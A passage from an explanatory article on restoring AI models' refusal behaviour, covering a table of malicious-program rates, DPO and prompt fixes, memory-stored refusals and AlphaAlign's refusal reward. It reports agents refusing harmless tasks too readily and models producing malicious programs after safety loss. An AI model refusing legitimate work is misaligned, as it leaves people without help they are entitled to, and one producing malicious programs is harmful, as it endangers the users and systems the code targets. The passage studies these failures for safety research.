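| Malicious programs successfully produced, with the new prompt | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

DPO recovered almost three quarters of the loss, though the gain was only 13 answers out of 400. It also reintroduced human preference data, so the repaired model no longer meets the definition in the first section. The prompt recovered just over a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent still solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems.

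Zhao, Zhang and colleagues stored examples of refusals in the agents' memory alongside the lessons from harmless tasks. This limited the rise in harmful behaviour, even when the memory also contained examples of completed harmful tasks. But the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too readily.

Another option is to include refusals in the reward. *AlphaAlign* (2025) proposes a program that checks whether the model refused and compares the result with a label for the request. The model earns the reward for refusing a request labelled harmful. No one has to compare two answers, so this can count as training without human preference data. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, and a mistake in those labels would train the model to refuse a legitimate request or comply with a dangerous one.
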